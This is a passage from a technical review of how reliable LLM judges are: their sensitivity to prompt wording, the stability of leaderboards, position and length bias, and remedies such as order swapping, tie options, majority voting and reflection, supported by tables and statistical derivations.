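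In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 human-labelled items from existing datasets. They wrote five versions of the instruction for each of four tasks and paired each item with two of them. One factuality prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another asks whether it is "accurate", and both require a yes or no answer.

The researchers also gave the judges an identical prompt a second time. They compared how often a judge's verdicts matched when the wording stayed the same with how often they matched when it changed. The difference is the agreement lost through rewording. The averages below exclude judges whose verdicts on the identical prompt matched less than 90% of the time on that task.

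| Task | What the judge sees | Reply | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | One summary | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Factuality | One statement | Yes or no | 0.057 |
| Preference | Two responses | A or B | 0.045 |
| Relevance | Two passages | A or B | 0.034 |

A loss of 0.181 means agreement fell by 18.1 percentage points. Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from the rating scale, since a judge with five possible replies can be inconsistent in more ways. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss shrank to 0.074, about a third larger than the loss for factuality.

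The two larger losses come from tasks in which the judge sees one text at a time. For pairwise verdicts, the losses are 0.045 and 0.034, or roughly one changed verdict in 20 to 30 comparisons beyond what repetition would produce. Judges vary a lot around these averages. On the preference task, Llama 4 Scout lost 0.131 and Gemma 4 31B lost 0.004.

The average pairwise losses may not be large enough to matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues set 0.02 as the smallest loss of practical importance, though they chose this threshold after seeing the first results. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so the researchers grouped the judges by company instead of treating each as independent evidence. With this grouping, the losses for coherence and factuality clearly exceed the threshold, but those for preference and relevance might not. The judges also included no OpenAI models,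 so these averages can't be applied directly to the GPT judges in the other experiments.

### Why the comparison needs a baseline

Agreement between wordings isn't enough to measure how sensitive a judge is to wording, because some ratings change even when the prompt doesn't. On the coherence task, rewording affected Llama 3 8B more than GLM-5.2, although Llama gave the same rating under both wordings more often (66.8% of the items, against 61.6%). When the prompt was identical, Llama agreed with itself every time, while GLM-5.2 did so only 67.0% of the time. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 33.2 percentage points for Llama and 5.4 for GLM-5.2, and most of GLM-5.2's changes would have happened without it.

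Subtracting the baseline creates a problem of its own, because noise can hide a real effect of wording. Suppose a judge chooses A with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. If the baseline averages its agreement with itself under the two wordings, the expected loss is

$$\text{loss} = (p-q)^2.$$

A judge that always chooses A under the first wording and always chooses B under the second has a loss of 1. A noisier judge that chooses A 70% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second also reverses its preferred answer, but its loss is only 0.16, because it gives the same verdict 58% of the time on repeated calls with one wording and 42% of the time across wordings.

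This is why Bellibatlu and colleagues set aside the results with low self-agreement. GLM-5.2's small loss on coherence is one of these, so it doesn't show that the model handles rewording well. Including all the judges lowers the average coherence loss from 0.181 to 0.158 and barely changes the other three averages.

The same thing happened when the researchers ran a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, through a direct interface and then through an agent harness that sent it the items in batches of 50 and gave no control over temperature. On coherence, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured loss therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, although the judge became less consistent by both measures.

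The formula also means that the expected loss is above zero whenever wording has any effect, so the size of a loss is more informative than its statistical significance.

JudgeSense may still count some changes that go beyond rewording. A program checked that the paired prompts had the same possible answers and didn't reverse the question, but no independent readers confirmed that the 40 pairs of instructions had the same meaning. The templates also differ in layout. The query starts 46% of the way through one relevance template and 9% of the way through another. Moving the article had a large effect in the summary experiments, so part of the loss may come from the position of the text rather than the words around it.

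### Two prompts that differ in more than wording

*The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts on ten questions, with 20 calls to each judge for each prompt. The answer with the most votes changed on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, or five of 20 cases. The second prompt added step-by-step instructions, so it changed how the judges were supposed to work as well as the wording, although Yagubyan calls the two prompts semantically equivalent.

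Using the majority of 20 calls removes much of the noise, but not all of it on close pairs. A judge that picked one answer 55% of the time under both prompts would produce opposite majorities about 29% of the time. Such close pairs seem to have been a minority in the main experiment, where the majority of 20 votes nearly always matched the majority of all 50. Changing the prompt therefore probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain. Even if all 20 cases were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 47%. A second batch of 20 calls with the original prompt would have provided the missing baseline.

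Zarei and colleagues' data allow such a comparison. They ran their summary comparisons once with a forced choice and once with an option to answer "Equal". The table shows how often a verdict changed between A and B, leaving out any that became ties. Both columns use prompts that put the summaries first. The repeat test covered 50 of the 200 articles and used the forced-choice prompt.

| Judge | Same prompt repeated | Equal option added |
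|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 16.7% |

The new prompt reversed far more verdicts than repetition did for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Repetition could account for most of the changes in the two reasoning models' verdicts. Without the repetition results in the first column, all four judges would have looked sensitive to the prompt.

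DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first is still the most surprising case. Its order disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, although it used the Equal option on only one of 1,200 pairs. About 264 of its 2,400 verdicts changed, and the first slot had a net gain of about 214. Roughly 239 verdicts must therefore have moved to the first slot and only 25 to the second, which is far too one-sided for random variation.

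The effect of offering Equal depended on the layout. With the summaries first, DeepSeek never chose Equal. Its order disagreement fell slightly, from 32.7% to 30.8%, even though 13.3% of its verdicts changed. Someone who tested only that layout could easily have concluded that the option was harmless for this judge.

An unused option can affect a verdict because the model still reads it before answering. However, the option may not have caused the change. Zarei and colleagues describe the prompts as differing only in the tie option, but the forced-choice version also instructed the judge to pick A or B and, if the summaries seemed very close, to pick the one it marginally preferred. The other version left out both instructions and allowed a preference strength of zero. Removing the instruction about close pairs could have made DeepSeek rely more on position. A third prompt, with a forced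 choice but no instruction about close pairs, would help separate the two explanations.

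## From unstable verdicts to rankings

Over ten runs on Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on one comparison in eight, but the same five models took the top five places every time. A ranking can be much steadier than the verdicts behind it because it averages hundreds of them, which largely cancels out random errors but not errors that favour a particular system's style.

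### Random errors and errors that follow style

Suppose a judge compares two systems' answers to 500 prompts with answers from a fixed baseline. System A is really better than the baseline on 60% of prompts and system B on 50%. If the judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random, A's expected win rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56,$$

and B's is 0.50. The errors shrink the gap from 10 points to 6 but leave A ahead. They also add random variation to the gap, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the judge would put B ahead less than 1% of the time. With only 50 prompts, the standard deviation would be 8 points and B would come out ahead about 23% of the time.

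Suppose another judge makes no random errors but is biased toward B's style, and gives B the win on 30% of the prompts where the baseline is better. B's win rate becomes $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$, while A's stays at 0.60. This judge gets 7.5% of its verdicts across both systems wrong, yet it ranks them in the wrong order, and adding prompts makes that order more certain.

Real judges have stable preferences of this kind. In the summary experiment by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave Qwen3-235B's summaries a win rate 13 to 16 points higher than the other three judges did, while GPT-OSS-120b gave the same summaries a win rate 10 to 15 points lower than the other judges did. Both figures combine the two candidate orders, so a simple slot preference can't explain the difference, and judging more articles probably wouldn't remove it.

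### Ten runs of the same leaderboard

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, each judge ranked ten candidate models by how often they beat a baseline, counting a tie as half a win. The principal judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the same top model, top three and top five in all ten runs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. No candidate beat the baseline overall in one run and lost to it in another. The order of models with similar win rates could still change between runs. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick (39.6%) finished ahead of Llama 3.3 70B (39.3%) in six runs and behind it in four.

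This stability is what the repeat flip rate would predict. If two runs disagree on a comparison with average probability $F$, the random variance of one verdict is at most $F/2$. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, with $F = 0.0494$ and 500 prompts, the standard deviation of a candidate's win rate is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0494/2}{500}} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 percentage points. Only models about that close together should change places often.

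Repeated runs can't reveal an error that is the same in every run. The baseline's answer always came first, so a preference for either slot would have affected all ten runs alike. That preference would have raised or lowered every candidate's win rate, which matters more for whether a candidate beats the baseline than for how the candidates rank against each other.

### Why the set of prompts limits the ranking

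A different set of prompts might have produced a different ranking even with a perfectly repeatable judge. To estimate this effect, Ayyagari used a bootstrap with 20,000 resamples. Each resample drew a new set of prompts from the original ones, with repeats allowed, picked one of the ten runs for each prompt, and recalculated the scores. Two neighbours on the leaderboard counted as separated if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in at least 95% of the resamples.

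A ranking of ten models has nine neighbouring pairs. With Gemini as the judge, the bootstrap did not separate six of these pairs on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval. The table shows how many pairs remained unseparated when only the prompts varied, only the judge's runs varied, or both varied.

| Benchmark and judge | Prompts only | Runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
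| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Including the judge's random variation as well as the variation across prompts left one more pair unseparated in one of the seven rows and made no difference in the others. Ayyagari therefore attributes the imprecision mainly to the finite set of prompts.

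The sizes of the two effects explain this result. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the win rate varies between samples of 500 prompts with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, compared with at most 0.7 from Gemini's repeat flips. Because the variances of independent effects add, the two together give a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Comparing neighbouring models on the same prompts cancels some of the prompt variation, but evidently not enough to separate most of them on Arena-Hard. The counts also depend on which models are on the leaderboard, because models with very different abilities would have fewer close neighbours.

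### Noisier judges and disagreement between judges

Each of the four judges kept the same model in first place through its ten runs, but three of them changed which models were in the top three or top five. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on how ties were broken, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Haiku's top five differed in 36% to 56%, even though Haiku changed only 0.13% of its individual verdicts. The models in fifth and sixth place were almost tied, so a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them.

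Replacing the judge can change the ranking more than rerunning it. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. On Arena-Hard, tau averaged 0.96 between Gemini's own runs. Between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.64, so they ordered about eight of the 45 model pairs differently. Between Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 it was only 0.42, which, with just ten models, is not significantly different from zero. Agreement on AlpacaEval was much higher, between 0.87 and 0.96.

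Some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may come from the way Ayyagari collected the answers. A length limit cut off about 13% of them, and the judges may have penalised unfinished answers differently. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, which may be because it favours its own answers or because it is more lenient about truncation.

Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings that he expected to hold, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all 10 runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. Some drop was likely, because adding judges gives each ordering more chances to fail. A fairer test is whether an ordering held in most of a judge's runs. By that standard, 13 orderings held for Gemini and 10 for all the judges.

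The judges of news summaries also ranked the four summarisers in broadly similar ways but agreed less on individual comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.29 to 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### AudioJudge's rankings and its accuracy on single pairs

Audio judges show an even larger gap between the two levels. Manakul and colleagues gave several models about 7,800 pairs of spoken chat answers and compared the verdicts with human votes. Each verdict could be a win for either answer or a tie, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of the systems and the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order.

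| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 0.973 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 55.6% | 0.973 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0% | 0.956 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.1% | 0.970 |
| Typhoon2-Audio | 42.9% | 0.668 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 32.9% | 0.615 |

Ties account for some of the low accuracy. People rated about a fifth of the pairs as ties, but the judges were prompted to declare them sparingly. If GPT-4o-Audio never declared a tie, it was right on about 70% of the pairs where people picked a winner.

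A moderate correlation with the human ranking can reveal little about single verdicts, as Qwen2-Audio reached one with accuracy no better than guessing. GPT-4o-Audio's correlation rose from 0.902 on a sample of 1,000 pairs to 0.973 on the full set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 0.805 to 0.973. Larger samples would raise the correlation if many of the judges' errors were random, but they also make the human ranking more precise.

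A judge's ranking can also correlate highly with the human ranking but order similar systems poorly. On SpeakBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ranking of 13 systems correlated at 0.91 with the human ranking when the judge combined separate verdicts on content, delivery and speech quality. The two rankings had the same top two and bottom two. But among the five systems that people ranked third to seventh, the correlation was −0.3. The judge ranked a pipeline built on Llama 3 third, while people ranked it seventh. The judge gave these five systems win rates between 37.7% and 42.9% on 82 instructions, which is too narrow a range to rank them reliably.

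### Whether length bias left the ranking intact

Manakul and colleagues found that every audio judge favoured the longer answer in pairs that people had rated as ties. GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of systems still correlated with the human ranking at above 0.9. They say this is because the bias mainly affects close pairs and doesn't favour particular systems.

The first reason limits the damage to rankings but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer on 70% of tied pairs, and ties make up a fifth of the data. A system that always gives the longer answer gains 20 points on those pairs, or 4 points overall, and one that always gives the shorter answer loses 4. The resulting 8-point gap could easily reorder systems with similar scores, though it would rarely put a weak system above a strong one. The length test also covered only tied pairs, so it can't show that length had little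 influence on the others.

The second reason is harder to accept, because a preference for longer answers must favour systems that write longer answers unless all the systems write about the same amount or the effect cancels out. Manakul and colleagues do not report average answer lengths by system to show that either was the case.

The correlation is weak evidence that the bias did no harm. AlpacaEval's ranking already matched Chatbot Arena's closely before its designers corrected for length, even though a model could then raise its win rate sharply just by giving more detail. Voters may also have favoured longer answers, and a shared bias would raise the correlation. A better test would check whether the systems that the judge ranks higher than people do also give longer answers.

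### Choosing one response to one prompt

In best-of-n selection, a judge's random errors don't average out over prompts, because each verdict determines the answer one user receives. The first judge in the example above, which gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random, would rank systems A and B correctly more than 99% of the time over 500 prompts. If the same judge chose between two answers for each user, one user in five would receive the worse answer.

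The choice is also likely to be harder, because the candidates often come from one model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared judges on two sets of answers to the same 650 questions. In the easier set, six models of different ability each wrote one answer per question. In the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed with candidate order on 7.2% of pairs in the easier set and 25.0% in the harder one. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14.3% and 43.6%. A judge that looks dependable when comparing different models may therefore be much less dependable when choosing among one model's answers.

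Small changes in a scoring prompt can also change which response ranks first. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score one response at a time against a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5. Some judges favoured whichever score was listed first, and others whichever was listed last. This differs from a slot preference, in which a judge favours a candidate because of its position.

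For each response, the researchers calculated two average scores, one from ten runs with the rubric in its usual order and one from ten runs with a balanced set of orders, in which each score option appeared twice in every position. They then ranked four responses to each prompt by each average. GPT-OSS-120b had the weakest position preference of the six judges, but its top response still differed between the two rankings on 21% of MT-Bench prompts, 36% of Vicuna-Bench prompts and 38% of news articles. Across all the judges, this figure ranged from 15% to 41%.

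These figures probably overstate the effect of rubric order. A judge that gives nearly the same whole-number score ten times will often leave two responses tied for first place, whereas averaging over different orders produces fractions that break the tie. Random variation could also change the winner, especially for GPT-OSS-120b, whose summary verdicts often changed in repeated calls. Comparing two batches of scores with the same rubric order would show how often the winner changes without reordering. The result still matters to anyone who deploys such a judge, because the user receives a different response whether the cause is bias, noise or a broken tie.

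These findings are consistent with the stable leaderboards. If the top response changes on a third of prompts but each system gains about as often as it loses, their average scores can keep the same order. If the changes mostly favour one system, its rank will change.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Averages can also conceal preferences that no ranking can represent. If a judge's preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a leaderboard that compares each system only with a baseline will have an order that depends on the baseline. With A as the baseline, C ranks above B because C wins most of its comparisons and B loses most of its own. The judge prefers B when it compares B and C directly, but the leaderboard doesn't include that comparison.

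*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measures such contradictions by the smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Each question has six answers, which form 15 pairs, and the judge sees each pair in both orders, so it gives 30 verdicts per question.

This count includes order effects as well as cycles. If the verdicts from the two orders disagree on a pair, at least one must change before any ranking can fit. Subtracting one change for each such pair leaves the changes that order disagreement alone does not explain. The table shows per-question averages for the harder set.

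| Judge | Pairs on which the orders disagree | Verdicts that must change | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| People (50 questions) | 5.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Across all 13 judges tested on this set, order disagreement accounts for at least 89% of the total. The measure therefore reflects order much more than cycles. The human figures are not directly comparable, because different people judged the two orders and their differences in taste count as contradictions.

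A small remainder doesn't prove that cycles are rare. When a judge picks the same slot in both orders, changing one verdict can make either candidate the winner, so the calculation can use whichever winner avoids a cycle and still change only one verdict.

Zarei and colleagues avoided this problem in their summary experiment by counting cycles only where every pair had the same winner in both orders. They found almost no cycles, but the filter left only 117 to 365 of the 800 groups of three summaries. Even with no cycles in 117 groups, the true rate could be about 2.5%. The filter also tends to remove close pairs, where cycles are most likely. The judges were coherent when their preferences were the same in both orders, but this gives little assurance about verdicts from a single order.

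### Consistent judges and correct judges

Contradictions put a lower limit on a judge's errors. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, the judge has made at least as many mistakes as the smallest number of its verdicts that would have to change to form a ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set, that number is 4.1 of 30, so at least about 14% of its verdicts were wrong. Across the 13 judges, the number of required changes correlated at 0.88 with error rates on questions with known answers. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a judge that picks a different winner when the candidates are swapped must be wrong at least once.

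Making a judge more consistent doesn't always make it more accurate. Xu and colleagues averaged over balanced rubric orders, in which every score appeared equally often in each position. This clearly improved agreement with human ratings in only eight of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The other four showed no clear change.

Consistency also doesn't limit how often a judge is wrong. A judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict on every call, choose the same answer in both orders and never produce a cycle, but it would be wrong whenever the shorter answer was better. Finding those mistakes requires correct answers or human judgements, and people who also prefer longer answers might miss them.

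## Swapping, ties, repeated sampling and other remedies

Swapping the order of the candidates can cancel a slot preference, and repeating a call can average out random variation, but neither remedy does both. Neither corrects length bias, which affects every call in both orders.

### What to do with the two orders

Suppose a judge slightly prefers candidate X to candidate Y but also leans towards the second slot. In the logistic model used earlier, let the quality gap in X's favour be $d = 0.5$ and the lean towards the first slot be $b = -1$. X then wins 38% of calls when it comes first and 82% when it comes second. Without the lean, it would win 62%.

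| Protocol | Calls per pair | X wins | Y wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 1 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Random order | 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Both orders, tie if they disagree | 2 | 31% | 11% | 58% |

Randomising the order of the candidates requires no extra judge calls. Over many pairs, each system appears in the favoured position about half the time, so the position bias largely cancels out in the averages. Randomising does little for a single pair, where the order may still have decided the winner.

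Averaging both orders doubles the cost and removes that coin toss. X's average win rate is 60%. If the lean is the same in both orders, the average favours the candidate that the judge really prefers, however strong the lean is. To see why, write $\sigma$ for the logistic function. The average is above one half when

$$\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b) > 1.$$

Since $\sigma(d-b) = 1-\sigma(b-d)$, this is the same as $\sigma(d+b) > \sigma(b-d)$, which holds exactly when $d > 0$. But a strong lean makes the preference harder to detect. With $b = -4$, X's average win rate is only 51%, and an experimenter would need thousands of calls to tell that from an even split.

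The third protocol declares a tie when the two orders disagree. For a leaderboard that counts a tie as half a win, this gives the same result as averaging one verdict from each order, because 31% plus half of 58% is 60%. The difference matters when someone needs a winner, because in this example the protocol produces one on only 42% of pairs, though X wins 73% of those. At temperature 0 it would always declare a tie here, because the judge's lean toward one position is larger than the quality gap.

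### Why repetition can't replace swapping

If a candidate wins each call with probability $p$, the chance that it wins a majority of five independent calls is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

Taking the majority of five calls raises a 60% chance of winning to 68% and lowers a 40% chance to 32%. Voting strengthens any existing preference, whether it comes from quality or position. When X is the better candidate but is always first, five votes reduce its chance of winning from 38% to 28%, and 101 votes reduce it to less than 1%, so the experimenter would consistently get the wrong verdict.

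Majority voting over repeated calls reduces noise well when the judge already clearly favors one response. If each call picks that response with probability 0.9, a majority of five picks it with probability 0.99. Close pairs need many more calls, about 65 to go from 0.6 to 0.95. At temperature 0, voting usually has no effect.

Jeon and colleagues ran SpeechJudge with its recommended vote over ten calls, and it still had the largest order effect in their tests. They ran the vote in each candidate order to measure that effect, not to combine the two results.

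The same ten calls would do more if five used each order. For the invented judge above, the outcomes are:

| Ten calls | X wins | Y wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with X first | 13% | 69% | 18% |
| Five in each order | 64% | 14% | 22% |

These figures don't predict how much SpeechJudge would improve, because its position bias and perceived quality gaps differ from those in the example. But splitting the ten calls between the two orders requires no extra calls, so there seems to be little reason to make them all in one order.

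### Dividing a fixed budget of calls

For a single pair, the best division is close to half and half. Let $x_1$ be X's win rate when it comes first and $x_2$ its rate when it comes second. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ calls in the two orders, the variance of the averaged rate is

$$\frac14\left[\frac{x_1(1-x_1)}{n_1}+\frac{x_2(1-x_2)}{n_2}\right].$$

For a fixed total, this is smallest when

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2}=\sqrt{\frac{x_1(1-x_1)}{x_2(1-x_2)}}.$$

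In the example the ratio is 1.26, so 56 of every 100 calls would have X first. That lowers the variance by only about 1% compared with an equal split, and the experimenter would have to know the win rates in advance. If the numbers of calls are unequal, it's important to average the win rates from the two orders, because pooling all the votes would bring back some of the judge's lean toward one position.

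A leaderboard needs a different calculation because calls can also go to new prompts. Three things make verdicts vary:

- $V_P$ is the variation between prompts in X's win rate, averaged over both orders.
- $V_O$ is the variation that the order causes on one prompt.
- $V_N$ is the random variation between calls with the same prompt and order.

With $B$ calls, an experimenter can judge $B$ prompts once each in random order, or half as many prompts in both orders. The variances of the overall win rate are

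$$\frac{V_P+V_O+V_N}{B} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2V_P+V_N}{B}.$$

Swapping every pair therefore gives a more precise win rate only if $V_O$ is larger than $V_P$. For a judge with no random variation that compares two evenly matched systems and changes its verdict with the order on a share $F$ of pairs, $V_O = F/4$ and $V_P = (1-F)/4$, so swapping is better when $F$ is above 50%. At 17%, close to the average that Norman and colleagues found on JudgeBench, the standard error would be about 29% larger with swapping than with new prompts in random order.

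Repeating calls in the same order is even worse when new prompts are available, because each repeat uses a call that could have gone to a new prompt.

This calculation assumes that new prompts cost nothing. Many benchmarks have a fixed set of prompts, and generating new answers can cost more than judging them. In such cases, it makes sense to judge every pair in both orders before repeating any call. At least a sample of pairs must also be swapped to measure how often the judge changes its verdict with the order, because randomizing the order hides these changes.

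When each pair matters, as in best-of-n selection, extra calls can be limited to pairs where the two orders give different verdicts. If 100 of 1,000 pairs get different verdicts, making two calls for every pair and four more for each of those 100 takes 2,400 calls, compared with 6,000 for six calls on every pair. This method doesn't recheck matching verdicts, which can still be wrong. In the example above, both calls choose Y 11% of the time.

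### Testing the tie rule against human labels

In his April 2026 study of remedies, Soumik compared a single plain call with a swap, in which the judge saw each pair in both orders and a disagreement counted as a tie. He also tested a combined method that added step-by-step analysis and rubric scores to the swap. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks appealing on the surface.

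| Judge | MT-Bench, one call | MT-Bench, swap | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, one call | LLMBar, swap | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

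Swapping alone slightly raised every judge's score on MT-Bench and lowered every score on LLMBar. This difference probably comes largely from the scoring, which counted a tie as correct only if the label was also a tie. People had labelled 24% of the MT-Bench pairs as ties, while four of the five judges declared ties on only 3% to 4% of those pairs in a single call. The extra ties from swapping therefore sometimes matched a human tie on MT-Bench, but they were always wrong on LLMBar, where one answer is always better.

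When a verdict flips with the order, a single call in random order is right half the time, but a tie always counts as wrong. The tie rule should therefore lower accuracy by about half the flip rate, so GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points would correspond to flips on about 22% of the LLMBar pairs. If a tie earned half a point, the expected score would match that of a single call. GPT-4o's accuracy fell because the scoring counted its contradictory verdicts as errors, not because swapping made it less able to recognise the better answer.

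Soumik checked the differences with McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs that one method got right and the other got wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on MT-Bench, swapping corrected 31 verdicts and made 12 correct ones wrong (p = 0.006). But with 20 comparisons on that benchmark, some low p-values were likely to occur by chance. After a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests, none of the five gains from swapping alone was significant, but three of the losses on LLMBar were significant (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama).

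The combined method's gains for Claude and Flash on MT-Bench remained significant after the correction. Soumik's alternative analysis, a regression, also found a third significant gain, for Claude with step-by-step analysis and no swap. The step-by-step prompt alone raised Claude's score from 58.0% to 65.2%, so swapping can't account for all of the combined method's 11.5-point gain.

Soumik argues that the fuller prompt makes verdicts more consistent across orders, because Claude's ties fell from 131 with the plain swap to 50 with the combined method. But for the other four judges, ties rose or stayed at 83. In a single plain call, Claude declared a tie on 98 pairs, but on only 14 when it analysed the answers step by step. A more likely explanation for the fall in Claude's ties seems to be that the analysis made it choose a winner more often.

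### An Equal option and written reflection

An experimenter can let the judge declare ties instead of turning disagreements into ties afterwards. Zarei and colleagues found that adding an Equal option to the plain summary prompt raised order disagreement in six of eight settings. They then combined this option with written reflection.

In this version, the judge compared summaries separately on consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. With reflection, it first assessed each summary on its own, then received both assessments when it made the comparison. The same assessments were used for both orders, so the order of the candidates couldn't affect them. Each pair takes two reflection calls and two comparison calls.

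The first column of figures gives the percentage of pairs on which the verdict differed between the two orders, using the plain prompt with a forced choice. The next four give this percentage for the separate criteria. The last column gives the percentage of pairs with the same winner in both orders when the judge had both remedies.

| Judge and layout | Plain prompt | Neither remedy | Equal only | Reflection only | Both | Same winner, both |
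|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0 | 73.8 | 44.7 | 61.6 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 45.9 | 82.2 | 61.1 | 63.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1 | 40.3 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 48.6 | 49.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2 | 32.8 | 19.1 | 40.9 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 23.7 | 34.1 | 21.8 | 39.2 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
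| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 45.1 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 32.7 | 37.5 | 48.0 | 30.9 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

Combining the Equal option with reflection cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in every setting. The Equal option alone raised disagreement in two settings, and reflection alone raised it in three.

The headline reduction is measured against judging by separate criteria with neither remedy, a baseline that did worse than the plain prompt in seven of eight settings. Compared with a plain forced choice, the full procedure lowered disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven settings and raised it by 29% in the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article first. This comparison is inexact because it sets disagreement on overall verdicts against disagreement on four criteria.

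Most of the new agreement consists of ties. With both remedies, the judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of pairs and chose the same winner on only 9% to 29%. With reflection and a forced choice, they chose the same winner on 37% to 73% of pairs.

Abstaining can still be good judgment if the judge does it on pairs where its verdict would otherwise depend on order. If a judge declared ties at random, it would lose stable and unstable verdicts in the same proportion, and reversals would remain the same share of the pairs on which it named a winner in both orders. For GPT-OSS-120b, that share fell from about 40% to 10% when the Equal option was added to reflection. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 45% to 21% with the article first and from 31% to 7% with the summaries first. These two judges mostly abstained on pairs where position would otherwise have decided the verdict.

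The other two models did less well. GPT-5-mini's share rose slightly, from 34.5% to 37.2%, when the summaries came first. When GPT-4o-mini chose a winner in both orders, it still reversed its verdict 42% to 51% of the time, choosing the same slot twice rather than the same summary.

Even selective abstention discards stable verdicts. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was given the summaries first and already used reflection, adding the Equal option removed reversals on about 29% of pairs but also removed consistent winners on about 40%. No one rated the summaries, so it isn't clear whether those winners were right.

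The average over four criteria also makes the remedies look more effective than they were on informativeness, which probably matters most to someone choosing a summariser. With both remedies, the median disagreement was 42.7% on informativeness, compared with 4.0% on fluency and 10.3% on coherence, where the judges mostly declared ties. The evidence for reflection is weaker than the evidence for the Equal option. Adding the Equal option to judging by criteria changed the reversal rate by more than the researchers' noise threshold in all 16 comparisons, while adding reflection did so in six of 16.

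### Using the verdict probabilities

A judge's text reply contains only one verdict, even when the model gave another verdict almost the same probability. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested ways of using the probabilities instead.

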